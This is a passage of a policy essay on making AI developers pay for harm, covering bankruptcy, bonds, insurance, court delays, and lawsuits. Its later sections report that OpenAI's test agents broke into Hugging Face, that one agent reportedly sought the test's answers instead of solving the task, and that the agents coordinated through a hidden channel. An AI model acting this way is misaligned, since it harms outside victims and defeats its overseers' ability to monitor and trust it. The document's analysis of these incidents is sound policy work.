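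Liability was only one cause of the bankruptcy. The company blamed lawsuits and official investigations, but also staff and computing costs and a business model that had never become profitable. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Google had also hired its founders. The case is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits destroy AI companies, but it does suggest how little may be left for claimants when an AI company fails for any reason.

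Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the chatbot technology, which set the starting bid for an auction. By then, 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence. Officials from 41 states argued that the hiring had put off other bidders, and the US Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also objected to the sale process.

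The judge let the sale go ahead and approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). But he put off deciding whether to approve legal releases that would protect Disney and the former employees from claims. The releases matter to claimants because, when a company has little money, its former managers and business partners may be the only others worth suing.

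Character.ai's auction ended on 2 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it would sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs, a new company, for more than $32 million in cash and other benefits. Disney would get its licence and some of Character.ai's legal claims for $20 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that cash makes up $24.7 million of the platform's price and that the sales still need a judge's approval at a hearing on 7 December.

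Together, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of Character.AI's liabilities. The company may have other assets, but it also has to pay for the bankruptcy and any further losses until the sale. The service would continue under a new owner. Buyers in a bankruptcy sale usually take over the assets without the company's debts, so people injured before the sale would probably have no claim on the money the platform earns afterwards.

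Frontier developers are thousands of times larger than Character.AI, but they could also lose their staff. Much of an AI company's value lies in its employees, who can resign and whom a court can't seize or sell to pay victims. A developer that lost its best researchers after a disaster might be able to pay far less than expected based on its accounts.

### Minimum capital and bonds

A legislature could require developers to have a minimum amount of capital before they release powerful models. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules may improve companies' decisions about whether to engage in risky activities and how much care to take, but may also keep out companies that ought to take part.

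His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. Any company willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant. If the law required $2 million in assets, it would exclude some companies that would have paid for the risk and run the plant fairly safely.

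The same problem would affect AI. A requirement of $1 trillion in cash would shut down every developer, including Anthropic with its $131.8 billion. A requirement of $10 billion would hardly affect the largest companies but would exclude most new ones, and even a company that met it would have far too little to lose. The smaller requirement would help mainly with moderate disasters, such as the hospital attack, by ensuring that anyone who released a dangerous model could pay for the damage.

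A company that met the requirement at release could still spend the money later. A bond prevents this by making the company deposit money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that the state can use if the company fails to pay. Judson Boomhower studied a bond requirement for Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). After the state tightened the requirement, small producers cut output and did less environmental damage. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some stopped altogether, but it was expensive production that had done more harm than good.

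That is encouraging evidence for bonds, but the Texas producers caused a familiar kind of damage, and officials could estimate the cleanup cost. Nobody knows the right size for an AI bond. A bond large enough to matter to a frontier developer would also be expensive. Anthropic's riskier debt trades at an interest rate of around 8.5%, according to thezvi. At that rate, borrowing $100 billion for a bond would cost $8.5 billion a year, less any interest the deposit earned.

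A bond would add little to what a healthy developer already has to lose, because the deposit would be part of its wealth anyway. It would help most if the developer got into financial trouble. The failing company in the earlier example had only $2 billion left and was willing to gamble. If its shareholders could also recover a $100 billion deposit by closing the company safely, a 10% chance of losing that deposit would cost them $10 billion on average. That is as much as they expected to gain from the untested model, so they would have no reason to take the risk.

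Even a $50 million bond would have been a large share of the assets of a small company like Character.AI. The bond might have reserved money for injured teenagers or prevented the company from offering its chatbots to the public at all.

### Liability for parents, investors and executives

The law could also make other parties pay when the developer can't. Shavell thinks this works if those parties have assets at stake and some control over the company. Parent companies usually have both. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could pay far more than most independent developers, and it can tell its subsidiary to delay a release.

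*The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, found that factories owned by some American subsidiaries released more toxic pollution than comparable ones after a 1998 Supreme Court decision gave their parent companies more protection from cleanup costs. The subsidiaries seem to have spent less on controlling pollution, since the increase did not come from higher production. Making parents liable for an AI subsidiary's harm could lead the subsidiary to spend more on preventing it, although the study concerns pollution that companies already knew how to reduce.

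A law could make shareholders, including outside investors, pay any damages the developer couldn't, in proportion to their shares. If Anthropic owed $1 trillion and paid $130 billion, an investor with 10% of the shares would owe $87 billion of the remaining $870 billion. Large investors would have good reason to look at Anthropic's safety tests before investing more.

But Anthropic's public shareholders could do little about what they found. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal, and a trust set up to protect the company's mission elects four of its seven directors. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion. Their shares have no votes, but they have influence because Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on cloud computing with each of them. Shareholder liability would be easier to defend for investors with that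 kind of influence than for someone who owns a few shares through a pension.

If shareholders could lose more than they invested, even those with no control over the developer would pay less for its shares. Raising money would then be more expensive for a dangerous developer, which would give it a reason to convince investors that its models were safe. However, rich investors might sell their shares to people who, like the developer, couldn't pay the damages.

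Making lenders liable could lead developers to take less care. A bank that might have to pay for a disaster would charge a higher interest rate, which would leave the developer with less to lose. A legislature could instead exempt lenders from liability but require that accident victims be paid before lenders in a bankruptcy. That would stop a developer from using debt to protect its assets from victims, though lenders might still charge more for the added risk.

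Executives could not pay for a catastrophe themselves, but they can lose their own money and go to prison. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for cases where the threat of losing a company's assets is too weak, though he notes that these penalties are costly for society. The threat of prison is as frightening to the head of a failing company as to the head of a rich one. It would also apply to the people who decide whether to release a model.

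Criminal law would normally require proof that an executive had done something wrong, since few people would support jailing someone who took every reasonable precaution. Courts would then have to judge how careful the executive had been, which strict liability avoids. Executives could also have the same reason to avoid test results that their companies can have under a negligence rule. A law could reduce that problem by making it a crime to release a frontier model without testing it, but it would then have to specify which tests were enough.

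Making executives personally liable for damages would be a milder alternative. It would have limited effect if the company or an insurer paid on their behalf, so the law would have to restrict such payments. Anthropic's co-founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, which ties their wealth to the company during that time. Requiring executives of frontier developers to hold their shares for longer would keep them exposed to losses from disasters that take years to appear, but they would also keep the full reward if a risky decision succeeded.

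None of these remedies would enable a company to pay $10 trillion. For harm of that size, Shavell's paper points to direct safety rules. But a company that obeys those rules doesn't pay for the expected harm that remains, so it may still release too many dangerous models.

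## Whether insurers would check the developers

A law could require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give an insurer a financial reason to examine their models. Weil wants the required coverage to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not legally deploy a model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. The premium would also make the developer pay for the risk from the day of deployment instead of years later, after a trial. Weil admits this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

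### What the insurer would do

Suppose the developer in the hospital case had needed $2 billion of cover before release. The insurer would first decide whether to accept the developer, a step called underwriting. Cyber insurers examine an applicant's security at this stage, partly because an insurer that asks no questions attracts the customers most likely to claim (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). An AI insurer might ask for the results of the developer's hacking tests and have its own engineers try to get round the model's refusals.

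The insurer would then set a price. If it thought the model had a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, it would have to charge at least $20 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.25%, it could charge $5 million, and the developer would save $15 million a year by installing them. (These figures are invented.)

An insurer could also make some safeguards a condition of the policy. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurer could keep inspecting the developer after a model is released. According to Trout's 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adds a surcharge when inspections go badly. However, courts can hold an insurer liable for safety services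 it provides, such as inspections, and this discourages some insurers from offering them.

After an attack, the insurer would investigate and might refuse to pay if the developer had broken the terms of the policy. That threat would encourage the developer to follow the terms, but a refusal could leave victims and their families with less money. A legislature could require the insurer to pay them first and let it recover the money from the developer afterward.

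### Capability tests as a condition of cover

Weil's requirement can't work unless somebody measures what each model can do. Under a hypothetical schedule, a model that completes fewer than a tenth of a set of practice break-ins needs $100 million of cover, and one that completes more than half needs $5 billion. If insurance costs 5% of the cover each year, the higher score costs the developer an extra $245 million a year. The developer would have a strong reason to seek a low score, and could lower it by, for example, giving the model poor tools or too little time. So the law would have to specify the tests and probably who runs them, which would make it a testing law in most respects.

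If a test missed a dangerous capability, the developer would carry too little insurance. But officials would have an easier job than under a law that prescribes safeguards, because they would only need to know what a model can do. The insurer and the developer would work out how to make it safer. This arrangement would keep part of the advantage Weil claims for liability.

Weil's requirement applies when a developer deploys a model, so it might not cover training or evaluations like those that led to some of the 2026 break-ins.

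### Why fuel tanks leaked less

The clearest evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations, which store fuel in underground tanks. Michigan used to run a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks. When it closed the fund, tank owners turned to private insurers. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the change made costly leaks over 20% less frequent. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

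The insurers achieved this by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they leaked. They had plenty of losses to learn from because American tanks have about 6,300 new leaks a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. An average cleanup cost $125,000, which an insurer could easily pay. The main precaution was also easy to check, because an owner has either replaced an old tank or hasn't. An insurer could therefore be fairly confident that a tank was safer before charging less to cover it.

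The study is good evidence that private insurance priced by risk prevents more accidents than a public guarantee fund. But it doesn't compare private insurance with liability alone or with required inspections, so it is not enough to support Weil's proposal.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) make a broader claim for tank insurance in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They find that it can lead to the right amount of care even where fines after a leak and compulsory precautions both fail, because small firms escape the fines by going bankrupt and ignore the rules on precautions. This is a weaker argument against required testing for AI, because a handful of frontier developers would find it much harder than thousands of petrol stations to ignore an inspector.

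### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper examines when insurance makes an industry safer. He now works in the AI insurance business, though he says his employer did not fund the research. Insurance weakens the insured company's incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. It can still reduce harm overall if the company was already taking too little care and the insurer's checks more than make up for the weakened incentive.

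Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes, mainly because of competition and overconfidence. He gives less weight to their limited assets as a cause, because insurers could not add much to what the largest companies already have. No company seems to carry more than about $20 billion of insurance in total, and Anthropic's cash at the end of September was more than six times that.

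How hard an insurer works to prevent losses depends on the market. Trout expects the most effort from a specialist insurer with a few large customers. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

He also thinks insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence, because under negligence an insurer can reduce its losses by hiring lawyers to show that the developer was careful. Under strict liability, it has to prevent the harm. Insurers do worse with harms that appear decades later, as with asbestos, and with crimes whose perpetrators change their methods, such as the hospital attack.

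Trout compares how insurers have priced four kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | How insurers treated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, when a government report said one in 20,000 | Later accident data favoured the insurers |
| Cyberattacks | Most policies had low limits or excluded catastrophes | Cyber insurance stayed profitable in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion |
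| Pandemics | Life insurers planned for them, but insurers covering interrupted business did not | Life insurers coped with COVID-19, while the others took heavy losses |
| Terrorism | Ordinary commercial policies included it at no extra cost before 2001 | The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices |

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't. An attack on a hospital is already on most lists of AI risks, so an insurer could at least try to price it. A model might also cause a disaster that nobody has listed. Trout wants insurers to run regular exercises to look for such dangers.

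The nuclear record is impressive, but insurers bear only the first layer of losses from an accident. Engineers also understand reactor failures far better than anyone understands how an AI model might fail.

Trout thinks insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but only under a carefully designed law. He would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry cover, for specified catastrophes and with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a pure captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and Trout thinks these would do little or nothing to correct their parents' decisions. He expects little from a broader law that required about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, because insurers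 would exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in.

Even a $2 billion policy would cover only a small share of the harm from a very large disaster. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion safety measure halves that chance. The measure would save the insurer $10 million in expected claims, and a premium discount of that size would not persuade a developer to spend $1 billion. For the discount to match the cost, the policy would have to cover $200 billion, ten times the most that Trout thinks any company can buy. The insurer could still refuse to cover the model without the measure, but its expected losses would give it little reason to insist.

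### What happened in cyber insurance

American officials once hoped that insurers would make companies secure their computers. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to offer discounts to companies that took them.

The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Insurers rely on long security questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Better security hardly changes the premium, so companies have little financial reason to invest in it.

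Insurers lacked data because the law did not require companies to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers also worried that a thorough inspection would drive customers to a less demanding competitor. Efforts to keep investigation findings from claimants also left insurers with less evidence about which safeguards work.

Schwarcz and Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), expect similar problems with AI, some of which may be worse. Insurers would lack data on attacks where nobody discovers that the attacker used a model. Experts also agree on little about how to make models safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer laws that require companies to report harms and test their systems, though they concede that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

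Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on a few safeguards to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives nervous insurers some of the credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout argues that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, so it discourages developers from deploying risky models too widely. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit without preventing any attacks, as long as premiums cover the claims.

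The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often make their customers safer than they would be without insurance. They think most of what insurers do is limit the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Competition is one reason for doubt, as Trout acknowledges. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement.

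Other scholars are more hopeful. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that government regulators generally know no more than insurers and are not paid for good results. Car insurers, for instance, developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective. An AI insurer under Trout's law would have a few customers and probably no competitors, unlike cyber insurers, which had thousands of varied customers and many competitors. That would remove the commercial pressure to inspect lightly, but the insurer would still need to know what to look for.

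### The market for AI cover

No such insurer exists yet. In late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, according to Trout. A general liability policy might pay, for example, if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone. Few policies mentioned AI, so insurers were carrying risks they had not priced.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Trout cites a November 2025 trade report that said Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are competing to provide dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it. Much of their business comes from companies nervous about buying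 AI products from young suppliers. For years, a few insurers have also sold guarantees of an AI system's performance, but these don't cover the dangers that a liability law for catastrophes would address.

Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer could argue that the hospital attack was a critical infrastructure failure, and if it succeeded, the developer would have to pay the families itself.

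Trout writes that by January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy enough insurance, because insurers were reluctant to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic later warned investors of the same problem in its prospectus.

Trout expects, based on his conversations with insurers, that a few would sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He thinks developers would probably find no sellers for cover much above $500 million. A legislature that simply required $2 billion of cover might therefore stop frontier development, which Trout does not want.

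The cost of insurance is also an argument against strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This argument seems most persuasive where the people at risk are customers, who would pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, and less so for the hospital patients, who bought nothing from the developer.

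### Why AI catastrophes are hard to price

An insurer must hold far more money to cover a rare disaster than to cover frequent small losses, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose it covers 10,000 petrol stations, each with a 2% chance a year of a leak that costs $125,000. It expects to pay $25 million a year, and in 19 years out of 20 it will pay between about $21 million and $29 million. Suppose instead that it covers one AI model with a 1% chance a year of causing a $2.5 billion loss. The average is still $25 million a year, but the insurer must have $2.5 billion available.

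If investors want an extra 8% a year for leaving that $2.5 billion at risk, the capital costs $200 million a year and the premium comes to $225 million. That is 9% of the limit, within the range that insurers described to Trout. So a high premium may mostly reflect the cost of capital, which a developer could not reduce much by making its model safer.

These calculations assume the insurer knows the risk is 1%. If five developers had operated for five years without a catastrophe, their record would be consistent with a yearly risk per developer of anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Expected claims on a $2 billion policy could be $2 million a year at a 0.1% risk or $220 million at 11%. The insurer would have to rely on tests and expert judgement to estimate the risk more precisely. Trout notes that testing an AI model to destruction is much cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear plant.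 But the insurer would then depend on the same capability tests as a regulator, and those tests could miss the danger.

Selling more policies may not spread the risk either, because many companies build on the same few AI models. One fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once, whereas a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Oregon. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how cyber insurers faced the same problem with shared operating systems and cloud providers, and limited how much cover they sold in response.

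### Pools, bonds and the government

Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The frontier developers would insure one another, pay premiums based on risk and vote for the board. The members would understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and each would have a reason to stop the others from causing a disaster. If they refused to cooperate, the government could push ordinary insurers into a joint underwriting association, a shared company that sells cover no single insurer will offer. Trout expects such an association to cost more than a mutual and do less to prevent disasters.

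A mutual insurer owned by the developers would be better at checking them than at paying for a catastrophe. If five developers each contributed $1 billion a year, the pool would take ten years to reach $50 billion, and one disaster could empty it. The members might also share the optimism that an outside insurer was meant to correct. Under a negligence rule, they would have an incentive to keep the industry's safety standards low, so that courts would expect less of them. Strict liability removes that incentive because low standards would not reduce what they owed.

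A proposal published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. This would give them a reason to monitor each other even if they did not form an insurer together. Trout doubts that this would be enough. American nuclear operators have shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

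Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors earn interest on the bond and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet has used such bonds for earthquake cover, according to a report that Trout cites. Seismologists can measure an earthquake and estimate how often one will strike, but an AI bond would need an agreed definition of an AI catastrophe and a credible estimate of its probability. Bonds might help pay victims, but investors who each held a small share would have little reason to inspect the developer.

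The government could insure losses too large for anyone else to cover. It did something similar for terrorism after 2001, when insurers withdrew and building projects stalled because lenders required insurance. Cyber insurers have asked for a similar arrangement, but it is still unclear which attacks the government would treat as catastrophic and what it would want from insurers in return.

Public insurance can make accidents more likely if careful and careless companies pay the same. America's oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, which Trout thinks gives companies no reason to be careful. In Michigan, leaks from fuel tanks fell after the public fund closed, which supports his view. Trout's proposed risk-based fee for training runs is meant to avoid this problem, but the government could charge safer developers less only if it could tell which developers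 were safer.

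## Whether courts would act soon enough

People harmed by an AI model receive damages only after a court settles which rule applies, they prove what caused the harm, and the defendant pays. Each step can take years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a developer could release several more before a court decides whether it should pay for the harm the first one caused.

### The Exxon Valdez

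The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Nobody doubted that the oil on the beaches was Exxon's, and Exxon could easily pay. It spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup, and in 1991 it agreed to pay the federal and state governments at least $900 million. A jury awarded fishermen and other Alaskans $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, an appeals court later halved the award, and in June 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million.

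Exxon paid for much of the damage within a few years, and disputes over punitive damages caused most of the later delay. The case therefore suggests that Weil's near-miss proposal, which relies on punitive damages, is more likely to face long delays than ordinary compensation is.

Congress moved faster than the courts. In August 1990, seventeen months after the spill, it passed a law requiring new oil tankers to have double hulls, though it let some older ships operate without them until 2015.

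Nineteen years is a long time in AI, where models closed most of the gap with humans on the SWE-bench Verified programming test within a year. A judge who took even five years to decide a case about an AI disaster would be ruling on a model that its developer had replaced long before.

### Why a clear rule can matter more than a fast one

Delay makes damages cheaper for the developer, which can invest the money until it has to pay. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would make the hospital attack, which would result in $2 billion in damages, one percentage point less likely. If the developer had to pay immediately, the safeguard would save it $20 million in expected damages. The table shows what that saving is worth today if the developer can earn 10% a year on its money and the court adds no interest to the award. These figures are invented.

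| Time until the developer pays | Saving if liability is certain | Saving if the developer sees a 50% chance of liability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20M | $10M |
| 2 years | $16.5M | $8.3M |
| 5 years | $12.4M | $6.2M |
| 19 years | $3.3M | $1.6M |

If liability is certain, the developer buys the safeguard as long as it expects to pay compensation within about seven years. If it sees only a 50% chance that a court will hold it liable, any delay makes the safeguard a bad investment. Courts often add interest to compensation, which would offset some or all of the effect of delay but would not make up for uncertainty about the rule.

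Weil responds to the worry about slow courts by arguing that developers act on the damages they expect, so liability can change a release long before a court awards anything. The table supports this argument, provided developers already know the rule. A developer has more reason to buy the safeguard under a clear rule with a five-year wait for payment than under an uncertain rule with immediate payment.

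Executives may care less about distant lawsuits than is assumed in the table, since many of them will have left the company by the time it pays damages. They could also expect a future Congress to change the liability rule.

### What *Garcia* settled

American courts have not yet given developers a clear rule. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 over her son's suicide. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes hers as the first case to claim that talking to an AI chatbot had caused bodily injury. The companies argued that product liability did not apply because a chatbot is a service. The judge disagreed in May 2025, reasoning that Garcia objected to features such as the lack of age checks, not to the ideas the chatbot expressed.

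The parties settled in January 2026, about fifteen months after Garcia sued, which is fast for a lawsuit. But the settlement left other families with only a preliminary ruling from one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow. The judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's factual claims were true, and the case ended before Garcia had to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death. A settlement can bring a family money sooner, but it leaves the law about as uncertain as before.

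Other cases are moving more slowly. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the claims. Nineteen months after the shooting, the court had not yet decided whether established law allowed such claims.

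Another pending case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, could be more useful to the hospital families. The claimant says that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at the request of users she does not name. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she has sued only the chatbot's maker and that her claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective product. A ruling in her favour could help people sue a developer when a stranger has misused its model.

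Copyright law shows how long it can take to settle a rule for AI, even when the claimants are rich and well organised. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, in 2020 for training an AI tool on its material. A federal appeals court ruled against ROSS in September 2026, more than five years after the company shut down. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text, so its decision does not settle whether developers may train today's chatbots on copyrighted material. No American court had settled that question by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

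### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face's investigators, an agent worked out that the platform might hold the test's answers and tried to get them instead of solving the problem.

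OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Citing a later lawsuit, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

These incidents complicate the choice between liability and required testing, because the tests caused the harm. A law that required more hacking tests without requiring secure places to run them could make such break-ins more common. A liability law would not cover these break-ins if it applied only to released models.

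Strict liability might be easier to apply to such tests than to the release of a chatbot. Millions of people use chatbots, but very few companies run hundreds of hacking agents with their safety filters turned off, so a judge could more easily find that the activity was not one of common usage. OpenAI would reply that reasonable care can remove the risk, for example by cutting the agents off from the internet. That argument could defeat a strict liability claim, but it would weaken OpenAI's defense in a negligence case if the company had not cut the agents off.

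### Proving what caused the harm

Hugging Face would find causation unusually easy to prove. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI could still ask a jury to reduce the damages because two flaws in Hugging Face's own software let the agents in.

An attack on the RubyGems software registry in May left less evidence. Independent researchers connected it to OpenAI's agents partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If an agent left no such clues, investigators might never trace it to its developer.

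Some victims may be unable to sue because they do not know that anything happened. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though California says the company had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

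OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. A developer that does not monitor its agents may be unable to warn the people those agents harm.

Claimants can obtain a developer's records through a lawsuit, but that also takes time. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered OpenAI to hand over information. He says the company sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted documents.

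A law requiring developers to report incidents promptly would help victims sue, because they would learn sooner that an AI agent had harmed them and whose agent it was. In this respect, regulation makes liability work better.

Causation would be harder to prove in the hospital case. The families would have to identify the model the attacker used and show that he could not have done the same damage without it. If he had used models from two developers, each would blame the other. Hugging Face needed only to show whose agents broke in, because no human attacker came between the agents and the harm.

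### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what its agents had done. He also asked for $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. Nvidia, an investor in OpenAI, has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, which makes a lawsuit less likely.

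Hugging Face might not have won much anyway. The agents reached no customer content beyond five datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other models and datasets available to customers. Compensation would probably have covered investigation and repairs, and perhaps some lost business. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", the kind of event for which Weil wants punitive damages. Those are very hard to win under current law.

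Liability depends on victims being willing to sue. A company that buys from a developer, works with it or shares an investor with it may prefer to settle privately. If the developer pays, it still has a financial reason to be careful, but other developers may never learn how much the accident cost. The hospital families would have fewer reasons to stay quiet because they have no business relationship to protect.

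### Injunctions instead of damages

The people who went to court over the Hugging Face attack mainly asked for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary injunction while a case is under way, so it may take effect years before any award of damages. A company that disobeys an injunction risks penalties for contempt of court.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law. It wants the court to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. LASST does not claim damages, which the law does not give to private claimants. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

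LASST may struggle to show it is entitled to sue, because the agents did not break into its systems. LASST argues that the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to the problem.

LASST also has to address OpenAI's state of mind. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the break-in either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but not from arguing that its staff did not know what the agents would do. A strict liability law would make that argument irrelevant to compensation.

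Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails from an outside party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI cannot regulate itself.

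The order would require third-party safety review before OpenAI releases new models, according to Bloomberg Law, as cited in La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. This would be close to an approval scheme for one company. A Florida judge would have to decide what counted as an adequate review, with less technical help than a specialist regulator would have.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with public safety or comfort) and of misleading people about its testing. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments.

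Bonta called the attack predictable given OpenAI's internal culture. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The penalties California wants are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If the court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. Even if it treated each of the 17,600 recorded actions as a violation, the total would be $88 million, less than OpenAI earned in an average day of the third quarter. California also wants OpenAI to give up money it made through unlawful conduct, which could cost it more than the penalties. The injunction would probably change OpenAI's behaviour more than either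 payment.

A court can issue an injunction against a developer too poor to pay damages, and the judge does not need to estimate the damages from a catastrophe. But the judge needs to know which precautions to order, and Weil thinks officials lack that knowledge. LASST's request partly avoids this problem because it would forbid a result and leave OpenAI to work out how to prevent it. The wording LASST proposes covers only *knowingly* accessing computers or causing someone to access them, so after another escape OpenAI could still argue that it had not acted knowingly.

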